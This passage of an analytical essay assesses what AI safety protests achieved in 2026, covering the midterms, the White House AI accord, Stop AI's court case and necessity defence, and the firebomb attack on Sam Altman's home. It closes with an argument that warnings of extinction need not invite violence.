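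Researchers could test this much as Madestam and colleagues tested the Tea Party, by comparing places where it rained on the day of the protest with places where it didn't. Irreplaceable's walkout reached 50 cities and campuses on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, and it presumably rained in some of them. But the San Francisco rally drew only about two dozen people, and if the others were as small, rain could hardly have changed turnout enough to measure.

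The votes are also a poor measure of support for Stop the AI Race, because the main complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution.

#### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on the same day. AI was a newly prominent issue, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But candidates mostly talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

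The same analysis found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the industry did poorly. This is more encouraging for the marchers than the party totals, but money is the more obvious explanation, since groups that wanted more safety or public control had outspent those close to the industry. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Protest may have encouraged some donors and volunteers, as Gelman would expect, but nobody has shown that it did.

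According to Transformer, the Democrats' victory made strong AI legislation much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

#### The White House commitments

Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

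Dozens of activists protested outside OpenAI's conference in San Francisco on the day of the signing. They can't have caused the agreement, because officials must already have negotiated it. They were also asking for something else, an end to OpenAI's ties with the administration. Stop the AI Race's own rally 12 days earlier had been its smallest of the year.

The attack on Hugging Face, the public resignation of an Anthropic employee and the companies' own appeals for help with pacing explain the accord much better than the protests do. Protest might have had an indirect effect by leading reporters to ask executives about a pause, as Trazzi hoped, but there is no evidence that any executive's answer changed because of it. The accord also gives the marchers little of what they asked for, since a company can pass an audit and keep training stronger models.

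### Stop AI's blockades in court

San Francisco prosecutors charged several Stop AI members after the group blocked OpenAI's doors and the road outside. In November 2025, an investigator for the city's public defender walked on stage during a talk by Altman to serve him with a subpoena to testify. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in which a jury considered whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

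Its members hoped to argue necessity, the defence that someone broke a law to prevent a greater harm. A California defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed, and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary. This is harder for a protester outside OpenAI than for a driver who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger, because the harm from AI is disputed and has no known date.

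The requirement that there be no legal alternative may be even harder to meet. PauseAI US trains volunteers to lobby lawmakers, and anyone can join a lawful march. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused the defence to people who had disrupted a tax office in protest at American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could have petitioned Congress. That ruling doesn't bind a California state court. Stop AI could also argue that its case differs because its members were obstructing the work they considered dangerous, whereas the tax office had no control over the policy in El Salvador.

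Even an acquittal would not oblige OpenAI to change anything or bind the next jury. The group mainly gains publicity from going to court, and news of the subpoena probably reached more people than the blockades had. A handful of activists risk fines, jail and court orders to stay away from the company. Because the group can bring out only a few people at a time, it loses a good deal when a judge orders three of them to stay away.

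### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outer gate on fire but injured nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that discussed humanity's extinction by AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

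PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. PauseAI said the suspect was never a member but had posted in its public online chat. Five months earlier, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had allegedly made. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both groups condemned violence then too.

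The April attack doesn't seem to have reduced support for regulating AI. Annenberg's surveys before and after it found opinion on regulation almost unchanged, and 68% of likely voters still backed a pause and a ban on superintelligence in September. The group's July march was probably about as large as the one in March. But polls and crowd sizes don't measure every kind of damage. After an attack, a senator may decline to meet campaigners, or an employee who was considering a march may stay home.

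The attack is unlikely to have helped the moderates either. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained because people saw it as clearly different from the extreme one. That contrast is probably weaker here, because the man accused of the attack belonged to no faction and his document describes the same fear of extinction that marchers describe from the stage.

#### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

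Altman wrote after the attack that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives, and he called for less heated rhetoric. The argument behind this is that if a few named people are about to kill everyone, hurting them can look like self-defence. Most listeners will take that claim as a reason to demand a treaty, but some may take it as a reason for violence. Trazzi warned the November crowd of this danger.

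Campaigners answer that a warning can be both frightening and true. They argue that people who sincerely expect a catastrophe can't keep quiet because a stranger might react violently, just as doctors couldn't stay silent about an epidemic. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had already made the same warning in 2023, when they signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so a rule against such talk would have to apply to them too.

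The belief that losing control of AI is a serious risk very rarely leads to violence. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% of likely voters agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That represents well over 100 million people, almost none of whom have attacked anyone. Altman's family could still be in danger, because even a tiny fraction of so many people can include someone dangerous, and more people will hold the belief if campaigners succeed.

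The movement's own reasoning is a strong argument against violence. If no company can end the race by stopping alone, attacking one chief executive would leave every other developer at work. It would also give governments a reason to treat the whole movement as a security threat.

An open, lawful movement may also make violence less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do, but only while they believe lawful protest has a chance. Telling supporters that superintelligence is a year away, when the treaty they want would take several, could make some of them give up on lawful protest. Organisers can reduce the risk of violence without softening their estimate of AI's danger. They can acknowledge that forecasts differ, criticise companies' decisions instead of calling executives murderers, and remove people from their chats for discussing violence.
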